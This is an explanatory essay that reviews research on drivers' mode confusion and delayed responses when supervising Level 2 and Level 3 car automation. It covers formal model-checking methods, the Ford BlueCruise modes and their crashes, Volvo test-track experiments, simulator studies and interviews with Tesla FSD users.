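The user's duties differ most between Level 2 and Level 3. To respond to a takeover request, a Level 3 user must know when Level 3 is available, recognise the request, and know which action completes the handover.

Novakazi and colleagues tested a prototype car that offered Level 3 automation only on certain roads, at up to 80 km/h, in free-flowing traffic and with clear lane markings. The driver accepted by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel until a loading bar filled. When the conditions were no longer met, the car issued a takeover request, and the driver had to press the buttons again. Putting both hands on the wheel did not complete the handover.

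Kim and colleagues asked respondents how they would take back control after a takeover request, allowing more than one answer. The most common answer was putting their hands on the wheel (73%), followed by pressing the brake pedal (55%) and turning the wheel (46%). Only 34% chose pressing a button.

Respondents were also more likely to expect a Level 3 car to keep steering after the driver presses the brake: 48% thought it would, compared with about 23% for a Level 2 car. If a manufacturer makes both cars respond to braking in the same way, many drivers will be wrong about one of them.

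### Comparing the machine with the driver's model

Around 2000, researchers developed ways to look for such errors before anyone drives the car. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann devised a formal method for comparing a machine with its user's model of it, and John Rushby automated the search. For a car, the method has four steps.

1. Write the machine as a set of states, one for each mode, and list the events that move it from one state to another. An event may be something the driver does, such as pressing a button, or something that happens on the road.
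2. Write the driver's model in the same form. Researchers can draw it from the manual or training material, from interviews, or from watching people use the system.
3. Combine the two into pairs, each consisting of the mode the car is in and the mode the driver thinks it is in. Both start in the same mode. An event then moves each of them according to its own rules, and an event that the driver knows nothing about moves only the machine.
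4. Find every pair that some sequence of events can reach, and pick out those in which the two modes give the driver different duties.

The last step compares duties rather than names because a driver does not need to know everything about the machine. In Degani and Heymann's method, a user's model may combine several machine states as long as the user's task never requires telling them apart.

People can search a small system by hand, but for a large one Rushby used a model checker, a program that explores every state the system can reach and, when it finds a forbidden one, lists the events that led there. He applied it to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In a known incident, a crew had adjusted the rate of climb while the autopilot was levelling off at the altitude they had chosen. The adjustment cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed past that altitude. Rushby's program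 found the same sequence by comparing the autopilot with a simple model of what a pilot would expect.

The mismatch can arise without a button. Bredereke's *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* gives the example of an automated wheelchair. In a forward curve, the back of the chair swings out and may hit an obstacle behind the user's head. The automation prevents this by changing direction or speed. The user cannot see the obstacle, so does not know why the chair did this, and from then on the chair behaves differently from the user's mental model of it.

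A search of this kind is only as reliable as the driver's model it uses. Shaikh and Krishnan, who use a related method to analyse driver, car and road together, say they do not validate their model of human behaviour and suggest treating it as a record of their assumptions. Their program also explores only a limited number of steps. If it finds a route to an unsafe state, the design is unsafe under those assumptions, but finding none shows only that the design is safe within that number of steps.

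### Ford BlueCruise's two modes

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, is a good candidate for this method because it has two modes that feel very similar. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how they worked in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E.

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Any | "Blue Zone" roads: mapped motorways that Ford has approved |
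| What the car monitors | Steering input and gaze | Gaze |
| Top cruising speed | 113 mph (182 km/h) | 80 mph (129 km/h) |

The driver must watch the road in both modes but may let go of the wheel only in hands-free mode. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode.

Now imagine a driver who has never heard of the switch at 80 mph but otherwise understands the system perfectly. In a simplified version, the machine and this driver's model look like this:

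| Event | What the car does | What the driver thinks it does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switches the system on, on a Blue Zone road | Manual to hands-free | The same |
| Driver switches it on elsewhere | Manual to hands-required | The same |
| Car leaves the Blue Zone | Hands-free to hands-required | The same |
| Driver accelerates past 80 mph | Hands-free to hands-required | Stays in hands-free |
| Driver switches it off | Either mode to manual | The same |

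The car can be in any of three modes, and the driver can believe it is in any of the three, so there are nine possible pairs. Starting from manual driving, the search reaches only four of them. In three, the driver is right about the mode. In the fourth, the car is in hands-required mode but the driver thinks it is in hands-free. This mismatch arises when the driver switches the system on in a Blue Zone and then speeds up to overtake a lorry.

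A fuller account of mode confusion would include the display, which could correct a driver who is wrong about the active mode. The hands-free and hands-required modes have different icons, and a driver who gives no steering input in hands-required mode gets a visual alert after 15 seconds, followed by stronger ones. In 2024, two Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles in crashes that NTSB attributed mainly to distraction, overreliance and, in one case, impairment, not to mode confusion. NTSB recovered some evidence of how drivers respond to alerts from one of the cars. Earlier on that trip, the car changed from hands-free to hands-required mode twice with an alert, and both times it detected the driver's hand on the wheel within two seconds. Two alerts on one trip are limited evidence, but if this driver had missed the mode changes, he was mistaken only briefly.

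The search result also depends on what counts as a duty. If the only duty is to watch the road, the two BlueCruise modes are equivalent and the search finds no errors. If keeping hands on the wheel when required also counts, it finds one. Both versions miss a change in braking behavior that the driver cannot see. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles it detects when the car is traveling above 65 mph (105 km/h), partly because it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. Below that speed, it may slow down for them. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. The driver's stated duty is the same at 60 mph as at 70, so comparing duties reveals no problem, but a driver trying to predict whether the car will brake for a stopped van needs to know that its behavior differs between those speeds. To catch this,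 an analyst has to compare predictions as well as duties.

### How likely a missed change is

Comparing states shows a designer which confusions are possible, but not which are common. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, by Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, adds probabilities. A Markov model describes something that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the state directly, only outputs that depend on it. The paper treats the car's modes as the hidden states and the driver's beliefs as the outputs.

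The model needs two sets of numbers. If the car is in mode i, then a_ij is the probability that its next mode is j, and b_ik is the probability that the driver believes it is in mode k. Since the car must go somewhere (or stay put) and the driver must believe something, for every mode i

a_i1 + a_i2 + … = 1 and b_i1 + b_i2 + … = 1

The framework distinguishes two errors. In a "miss", the driver thinks the automation is on when it is off, and does nothing. In a "false alarm", the driver prepares to act although the automation is on. Misses are usually more dangerous.

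Janssen and colleagues illustrate this with the Tesla Model S of the time. One pull on a lever started adaptive cruise control, and two quick pulls started automatic steering as well. If the car registered only one of the two pulls, the driver might sit back and watch, believing the car was steering when it was not. On a straight road, the driver could go on believing this until the car failed to follow a bend. Janssen and colleagues found at least six modes in this system by counting the situations in which one setting could produce different beliefs. Only one of these modes fits the usual description of Level 2.

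Models like this get large quickly. With N known modes and one extra for anything the designer has not thought of, a model can have up to 2(N + 1)² links, or 32 for a car with three modes. Janssen and colleagues reduce this to 16 in their simplest example by leaving out the extra mode, along with beliefs they consider unlikely. They had no measured probabilities for the links, so for now the framework is a way to organise evidence that researchers would still have to collect.

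It also does not explain why a sensible driver would hold a false belief. For that it helps to reverse the model and let the driver infer the mode from cues, such as an icon, a chime or the feel of the wheel. Take some invented numbers. On a certain stretch of road there is a 10% chance that the mode changes, and if it does, the driver has a 30% chance of missing the cue. The driver never imagines a cue that was not there. Having noticed nothing, how sure should the driver be that nothing changed? By Bayes' rule,

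P(no change, given no cue noticed) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.9 / 0.93 ≈ 97%

The driver has good reason to be confident but will still be wrong about once in 31 times. Over a trip with ten such stretches, the chance of missing at least one change is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

The calculation assumes that drivers know how likely they are to miss a cue. A driver looking at a phone might miss 90% of cues, and after noticing none should be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 91% sure, barely more than the initial 90%. But drivers who do not allow for their own distraction will still feel 97% sure.

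A driver who has never heard of BlueCruise's switch at 80 mph is in a worse position, because they give that change a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no cue can raise a probability of zero. When a new icon appears, the driver will look for another explanation. Cues can also be ambiguous. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, gives the example of a car that slows down on a hill, which the driver takes as a sign that adaptive cruise control is responding to traffic.

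### Sixteen drivers and two displays

Novakazi and colleagues tested whether a better display would prevent these errors. In September 2022, 16 drivers aged 23 to 70 each spent about 45 minutes in a modified Volvo XC90 on a road near Gothenburg. All of them had adaptive cruise control in their own cars. The Level 2 system was Volvo's real one, but the Level 3 system was simulated by a driver hidden in the back seat, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Level 3 was available for about eight minutes in each direction. Halfway through, the researchers switched displays, in an order that varied between participants. One display had led to misunderstandings in an earlier study, and the researchers had designed the other to make the system's abilities and the driver's responsibilities more explicit.

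| Type of error | Older display | Newer display | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Doing something inappropriate, such as trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Failing to do something the car requested | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The newer display did not reduce the total number of errors. Novakazi and colleagues compared video of each error with what the driver said at the time and in an interview afterwards, and concluded that most errors came from beliefs people held before the drive. One driver thought the systems could be used anywhere, although the researchers had explained the limits beforehand.

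The two drivers who failed to respond had received a takeover request while in Level 3. Both noticed it but mistook it for a Level 2 warning about where their hands were, so they adjusted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons.

Drivers confused Level 2 and Level 3 in both directions. Some treated Level 3 as if it were Level 2, keeping their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This wastes the benefit of the system but is not dangerous. Others let go of the wheel in Level 2, which is unsafe.

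The study is weaker evidence against displays than its conclusion suggests. The researchers chose the causes of errors from four categories, all of them beliefs: the driver's idea of the system's purpose, expectations from media and other people, experience with other cars, and trust in particular situations. They had no category for a confusing display, so they could not attribute any error to one. They attributed 24 of the 25 cases of mode confusion to the driver's idea of the system's purpose, but that category included not knowing the difference between Level 2 and Level 3, which is close to a description of the confusion itself. One driver who let go of the wheel in Level 2 complained that "it's not clear when it wants to help me", which could just as well be a criticism of the display.

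Five people also made all 37 of the inappropriate actions, so one or two drivers could have changed the comparison between the two displays. The researchers say they did not include both displays to compare their effectiveness directly. Volvo Cars supported the work. The study shows that a clear briefing and a redesigned display together were not enough to prevent confusion on a first drive. It cannot separate the effect of drivers' beliefs from the effect of a display that still was not good enough, and it does not cover what happens after a few weeks of use.

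### Owners who do not know what their car has

Drivers can also be wrong about which modes their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, surveyed 1,487 American owners and lessees of cars from 2021 or later. An independent catalogue listed both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard on all of these cars. Yet 17.1% of the owners said their car did not have adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it did not have lane keeping. Many of those who were wrong were confident in their answer.

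In terms of the formal comparison, these drivers' models lack a state. If such a driver presses the wrong button and starts adaptive cruise control, the car's behavior will surprise the driver, whose model cannot explain it. Being unaware of a function is probably less dangerous than relying on one that the car does not have. The survey could not measure how common the more dangerous mistake is, because it included only cars with both functions.

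Owners who were wrong or unsure tended to report that they lacked information or had never tried the function. Those who were right and confident more often mentioned having used it, an explanation from the dealer, or clear feedback in the car. Explanations and feedback may produce correct beliefs, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish this, because people who are interested in the technology are also more likely to try it, ask the dealer about it and notice the icons.

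### Whether better displays can solve the problem

Many researchers have proposed displays as the remedy, with good reason. Mohammad and colleagues found that earlier studies of display design had mixed results but consistently showed that poor displays make mode confusion worse, so replacing a poor display should remove some of the confusion. In the invented example above, a cue that drivers miss 5% of the time instead of 30% would cut the missed changes on each stretch from 3% to 0.5%. Even Novakazi and colleagues accept that a display could correct some behaviour without changing what the driver believes. A message telling the driver to press the buttons as well as hold the wheel might have corrected both failed takeovers in their study.

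Displays should therefore help most when drivers know the modes but have missed a change. They should help less when drivers see the right icon but misunderstand it, or assume the car works like another one. It is not known which group is larger, and the 25 cases from Gothenburg are too few to settle it. Manufacturers can also change parts of the car other than the displays.

Designers can also reduce confusion by changing the modes themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that after a takeover request, the car should always return to fully manual driving, so that the driver never has to work out which functions are still running. This suits a driver who has just received a request and has both hands on the wheel, but if a car dropped all its assistance when a hands-free driver passed 80 mph, nobody would be steering. Kim and colleagues also want the rules for changing modes to be consistent.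 Several researchers have recommended offering fewer modes, though Mohammad and colleagues think that strict limits are impractical because regulations and manufacturers' strategies vary so much.

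## Why drivers watch a hazard and do not brake

A driver can know which mode is active and still be wrong about what the car will do. On a Swedish test track, more than a quarter of the drivers supervising an automated car let it hit an object in their lane, although nearly all of them were looking at the road ahead and had been told to intervene when necessary.

### Three experiments on a test track

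*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and controlled its own speed as it followed a robot-controlled XC90 at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the cars approached an object in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a stationary car or a full garbage bag. The object was briefly visible from a bend, more than ten seconds before the participant's car reached it, until the lead car hid it. The lead car then swerved around the object, leaving the participant about three seconds before reaching it.

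The experiments differed in what drivers learned beforehand, what reminders they received, and whether the car braked for the object.

| Preparation | Drivers | Reminders | Object | Did the car brake? | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief instruction to supervise a car "designed to be capable of driving itself" | 30 | None | Stationary car | Yes | 0 |
| Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | 16 | To watch the road | Garbage bag | No | 5 |
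| 30-minute class, with videos of situations the car could not handle | 60 | To watch the road; for half, also to hold the wheel | Stationary car or garbage bag | No | 16 |

With only a brief instruction and no reminders, many people stopped supervising. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Six steered away from the object, but only one did so before the car began to brake. The car stopped by itself, so their reliance on it did no harm.

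The drivers who read the manual got a warning message if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and if they looked away for longer, the car also slowed gently. None of them looked away for more than eight seconds. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing. The car steered back on its own after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have taught those drivers that waiting works. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

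The class was a stronger attempt to correct drivers' beliefs. Most participants took it between a day and two weeks before the drive. It covered their duty to intervene, explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and described a case in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed.

Of the 76 drivers whose cars did not brake, 21 (28%) hit the object. The rate was almost the same for the stationary car (8 of 30) as for the garbage bag (13 of 46), so it is unlikely that drivers crashed only because the bag seemed harmless.

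Some drivers in the experiments crashed despite reminders and instruction. The experiments cannot show how many crashes the instruction prevented, because the drivers with the least instruction had a car that braked. No one drove the route by hand, and some people might have hit the object in an ordinary car too, so the 28% figure does not measure how many crashes automation caused.

### What the drivers who crashed said

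Of the 16 people who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this". Another admitted that they should have braked, but said "when I was going to brake it was too late".

When the researchers asked why they had trusted the car, several drivers mentioned how smoothly it had kept its lane and its distance. One reasoned that it had braked for the lead car all the time and "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". The driver in the earlier calculation makes the same mistake by counting moving and stationary vehicles together. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced these drivers more than whether the vehicle ahead was moving or stationary.

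One driver who had read the manual almost started to steer around the bag, but expected the car to do it. "I did not know that I should act on my own," the driver said, although the manual made the driver responsible for safety. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in that experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

Gustavsson and colleagues analysed the interviews further and found that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, according to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021). On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

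However, people gave these answers after the event. Drivers who have just hit a balloon may find it natural, and less embarrassing, to explain that they trusted the car, while those who swerved around it have a reason to report less trust. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

### How waiting uses up the time

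Victor and colleagues explain the crashes by an expectation mismatch. Step by step, it would work like this:

1. The driver sees the object and recognises that it is in the lane.
2. The driver predicts that the car will brake or steer, and so leaves the controls alone.
3. The object gets closer and the driver waits for the car to respond. At first, the lack of braking proves nothing, because the car may simply not have started yet.
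4. Eventually the driver realises that the car is not going to act, and takes over with too little time left.

In *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, Liu and Hiraoka (2019) describe a similar comparison between what a driver predicts and what the car does. They observe that drivers usually realise only in hindsight that they trusted the car too much.

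Waiting is expensive at motorway speed. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 70 mph (31.3 m/s) and with hard braking of 8 m/s², that is

31.3² / (2 × 8) ≈ 61 m

Suppose the van from the opening example comes into view 150 m ahead, and a driver who expects no help from the car needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the danger and press the brake. Each second of waiting uses up another 31 m, about half the stopping distance.

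| Extra time spent waiting for the car | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 m | Stops 42 m short of the van |
| 1 second | 139 m | Stops 11 m short |
| 2 seconds | 171 m | Hits the van at about 41 mph |
| 3 seconds | 202 m | Hits the van at about 64 mph |

A driver who takes over only after the car fails to brake at the usual moment would have almost no time left to react, though waiting might seem safe. In the experiment where the car did brake, it started two seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car covers 63 m in two seconds and needs 61 m to stop.

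Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a theory called predictive processing might explain the waiting. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, and a person acts or revises the prediction when it differs enough from what they sense. The relevant signal is looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina as it approaches. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more looming before reacting than one who expects to do the braking, because some looming is normal before the car slows down.

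A little geometry shows what that tolerance costs. An object of width w at distance d takes up a visual angle of about w/d, and if the driver approaches it at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about

wv / d²

Because the distance is squared, a driver who tolerates four times as much looming starts braking at half the distance. A driver who starts braking 100 m from the van at 70 mph stops with 39 m to spare. A driver with four times the tolerance starts at 50 m and hits the van at about 30 mph. The factor of four is invented, and nobody measured such thresholds on the test track.

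Pipkorn and colleagues cite some support from a 2019 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues. In that study, adaptive cruise control failed without warning as the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. Neither group had to press the accelerator, but only the drivers with adaptive cruise control had reason to expect the car to brake.

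On the test track, most people who avoided the object steered around it, and only 6 of the 76 braked at all. Steering can still avoid a collision when it is too late to brake, but it needs a free lane or shoulder. With traffic on both sides, the driver behind the van would have to brake.

### Whether holding the wheel helps

Many carmakers require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, partly so that they can act quickly. Pipkorn and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing 30 drivers who were reminded to hold the wheel after the class with 30 who were not. The reminders worked for 28 drivers, who had their hands on the wheel more than 13 seconds before reaching the object. Nine drivers in the reminded group crashed, compared with seven in the other group.

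Drivers with the requirement did not steer sooner either. Half of them had started to steer by 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, while half of the drivers without it had started by 1.6 seconds before. The difference could easily be due to chance. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

Reported trust made a clearer difference. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Judging from video, both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the high-trust drivers steered later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. Both groups seem to have noticed something at about the same time but drawn different conclusions about whether they or the car would deal with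 it.

Holding the wheel may still help when the car's steering fails. In a conference paper, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) compared how hands-on and hands-off drivers responded when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Hands-on drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and hands-off drivers after 8.5 seconds. Every hands-on driver responded before the car crossed the lane boundary.

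The two findings are compatible. When a car drifts, the driver may feel the wheel behaving oddly or correct the steering by reflex, as Pipkorn and colleagues suggest for abrupt steering errors. When a car heads straight for a stationary object, the driver feels nothing unusual in the wheel, because the steering is the same as it has been for the last half-hour.

### Hazards seen in time and acted on late

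The test track had no manual driving for comparison. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared manual and automated driving in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Forty-eight people drove along a city street at 30 mph four times, manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation, once each in daylight and after dark. Every drive had six events, about one a minute. In three, a pedestrian crossed the road or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. In the other three, the pedestrian or car stopped in time, so the driver did not have to act.

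An eye tracker recorded when drivers first looked at each hazard. In five of the six types of event, this time did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. In the sixth, drivers looked slightly earlier with the automation on, which Lee and colleagues think may be a chance result. But once the hazard became real, drivers braked or steered later with the automation on. The times below are measured from the moment the hazard became real.

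| Hazard | Driving by hand | With automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 m during a one-second delay. People driving by hand were more likely than people supervising the automation to slow down or steer as a precaution for pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb. Supervisors tended to wait until the danger was obvious.

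Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond, or may have needed longer because their hands were off the wheel. The first explanation is less convincing here than on the test track. The researchers had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard, and it had not handled any earlier hazards that could have persuaded them otherwise.

Another possible explanation is that participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, but braking or steering switched it off. Slowing down early for a pedestrian who might stop anyway could therefore mean switching off the automation unnecessarily, a drawback that doesn't exist in manual driving. The study is good evidence that drivers can see a hazard in time and still act late, but weaker evidence about why.

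### Loss of vigilance

The drivers who crashed may have been looking at the road without paying attention, and so failed to register the object.

Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although video showed they were looking at the road ahead when the object first came into view. Of the 16 who crashed after the class, 38% glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road continuously for the last two seconds. The claim that people crashed with their eyes on the object is therefore fair for the final moments, but not for the whole approach.

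Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, studied the whole drives of 54 participants from the same experiments. Those who had earlier looked at the road less, stared more narrowly at its centre, or responded slowly to attention reminders were more likely to crash.

Other research links automation to poorer attention. Lee and colleagues describe a 40-minute study by Greenlee and colleagues in which people pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Their ability to tell dangerous events from harmless ones declined more during Level 2 driving than during manual driving. Macquarie University reports that people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers and overestimated their readiness to respond (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). Slower recognition is consistent with the Leeds result, since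 a driver can look at a pedestrian without yet recognising a danger.

Poor vigilance cannot easily explain all of the late responses. The Leeds drives lasted only about nine minutes and had an event every minute, yet drivers still acted late. On the track, drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered later. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who did not. This difference was not statistically significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but it suggests that poor vigilance and the expectation that the car will act may combine to cause crashes. The expectation delays the driver's response, and a driver who also notices the object late has too little time left to avoid it.

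The effects of expectation and attention are hard to separate because expectations also affect attention. A driver who believes the car can cope has less reason to watch the road. In the experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, an introduction that raised trust made people look away for longer and crash more often. DeGuzman (2019) studied 16 drivers trained to recognise situations in which the automation would fail. When they could predict a failure, they monitored the road differently beforehand, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. But a predictable failure also gives drivers more warning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of expectation either. A more direct test would change what drivers expect while keeping the car the same, and one American experiment varied training and capability separately.

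### Slow hands and feet

Drivers might also understand that they have to act but be slow to regain control. When people steer by hand, what they see continuously guides their movements. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that automatic steering interrupts this link. They also cite an experiment in which drivers who took over to avoid an obstacle were less stable than people who had been steering all along.

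If slow movement were the main problem on the test track, holding the wheel should have helped at least a little, and it did not. But resting hands on a wheel is not steering, and Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers may need to apply some force to stay involved. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and almost half never steered. Slow movement can explain why a driver responds late, but not why a driver never responds. The study of adaptive cruise control is also evidence against this explanation, since both groups had to move a foot to the brake.

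In a second test-track experiment, reported in Pipkorn (2020), *The automation effect*, drivers used a system that did not need supervision and received a request to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. All of them took over and avoided the hazard, and they performed about as well as they did after driving manually. People can evidently recover from up to about 15 minutes of automation if they get a request in time. But the request made it clear that they had to act, regained their attention, and gave them time to get back to the controls. All three explanations predict that such a request would help, so the experiment does little to decide between them.

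### Trust in the test track

Participants may also have felt that nothing bad could happen. They were Volvo employees in a Volvo experiment, with a safety driver in the back seat, no other traffic, and a balloon or a bag in the road. Some who hit the bag said that this was a controlled test and that a crash would probably not have been dangerous. A participant who said "I trusted the car" may partly have meant "I trusted the people running the test".

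This alternative is the hardest to rule out, because the experiments never varied how safe the situation seemed. Everyone was on the same track, but some people may have found it more reassuring than others, and that could produce the link between trust and crashing. Pipkorn's later experiment, in which nobody crashed, doesn't settle the matter, because those drivers had taken over and could no longer leave the hazard to the car.

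The simulator in the Leeds study was at least as safe for participants as a test track, and equally safe whether they drove by hand or supervised the automation. A general feeling of safety therefore can't explain why the same people acted later with the automation on. That feeling could still make them more willing to wait and see what the car does, so crash rates may be higher on a test track than in traffic. Pipkorn and colleagues note that such experiments are hard to make more realistic without exposing people to a real risk of crashing. Evidence on this point has to come mainly from public roads, where drivers have no safety driver behind them.

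## Supervision on public roads and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

On public roads, drivers face real traffic with no researcher in the car. Naturalistic studies, which record people's ordinary trips, have repeatedly found that drivers look away from the road more when a Level 2 system is on. After two fatal crashes in 2024, investigators also had recordings of the drivers' gaze just before impact. Such recordings are good evidence of where a driver was looking but much weaker evidence of what the driver believed.

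### Glances, phones and warnings in everyday driving

The NTSB reviews research on driver attention with Level 2 systems in its report on the two crashes. Reagan and colleagues (2021, 2025) found that drivers used phones and in-car screens more with a Level 2 system on than when they drove by hand. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers also looked away from the road for longer with these systems on, on average and in their longest single glances.

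Because drivers choose when to switch these systems on, the road could account for part of the difference. They may use them mainly on quiet motorways, where they might look away more in any car. Comparing two automated systems avoids much of this problem, provided people use both on similar roads. In 2025, Reagan and colleagues reported considerably more non-driving activity with a carmaker's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its older one. One would expect this from Bainbridge's argument about plant operators.

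Even a driver who understands lane centring well may look away from the road for longer when it is on, because a car that holds its own lane makes a glance at the screen less risky in one respect. Lane centring does not help, though, if there is a stopped vehicle in the lane. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compares a computer model of how drivers divide their attention with a year of data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, which employees also used for commuting and leisure. The model somewhat exaggerated the effect of the automation, as the glances it predicted were slightly too long with lane centring on and slightly too short with it off.

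Drivers also break rules they evidently know. In a naturalistic study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel got an initial warning for having their hands off it every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Some warnings may have been false, because a sensor that measures force on the wheel can miss a light grip, but a driver warned this often almost certainly knows the rule.

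### What regular users believe

The IIHS telephone survey about system names mostly reached people who had never used such a system, but an IIHS survey published by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli in 2024 covered owners of cars with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. According to the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Those who were more comfortable doing so also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

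Owners of all three makes said they were more likely to do such things with the system on, and thought it safer than doing them while driving by hand. A driver who is going to unwrap a sandwich anyway may indeed be safer in a car that holds its lane, but the benefit can disappear if the system also leads people to do such things more often. Another IIHS study, by Cicchino (2024), compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

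The survey shows that many owners greatly overestimate what their cars can do. It does not establish that these beliefs cause the behaviour, because someone who already reads messages at the wheel has a reason to believe the car can cope.

### Learning to supervise Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more than the motorway systems described so far. The driver enters a destination, and the car steers, chooses lanes and handles junctions all the way there, including on city streets. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout.

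Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months, 15 of whom used it at least 90% of the time. Several thought it drove better than they did. One said "the car saw everything" in a storm when he could barely see through the windscreen.

Yet the people quoted did not think the car could do without them. One said he was "always looking for it to make a mistake", and another called the job babysitting. A third said he had to watch both the traffic and how the car was dealing with it, as if there were "almost 2 sets of drivers". These users understood their duty but could not always carry it out. The man who described the two sets of drivers also said he had once fallen asleep on the highway. Another said that on long drives "you could zone out" and forget you were driving.

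Most had taught themselves to use FSD. Ten of the 17 named YouTube as a source of information, and one woman had learned by watching her husband. They had also found their own ways to limit the risk. Some used FSD mainly on highways or on roads where they knew it did well. Some pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at a junction, and one switched the system off from time to time "just to stay sharp".

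Mukherjee and colleagues found their participants through social media, personal contacts and referrals, so the group probably contains more enthusiasts than a random sample of owners. The interviews took place between March and July 2024, and Tesla has since replaced the software several times. The interviews show how a person can know the rules, distrust the car and still doze off, but not how common this is.

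### When there is no short list of limits

FSD also changes what a driver can learn about a system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how the technology has moved away from the older design, in which separate programs detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. In the older design, engineers write many of the rules by hand, so a limit can be a deliberate choice. For example, Ford decided that its cruise control should not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford could have explained this limit in one sentence in the manual, and a driver could have remembered it.

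An end-to-end system instead uses a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. Tesla switched to this design with version 12 in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code. Developers usually train such a network first to copy human drivers, then to handle rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, by rewarding it for driving safely and smoothly. The network has no hand-written rule for stopped vans. It will probably handle one well if the van resembles enough of the training examples, but may not if the van is lying on its side or covered in reflective film. Nobody can give the driver a complete list of such cases in advance.

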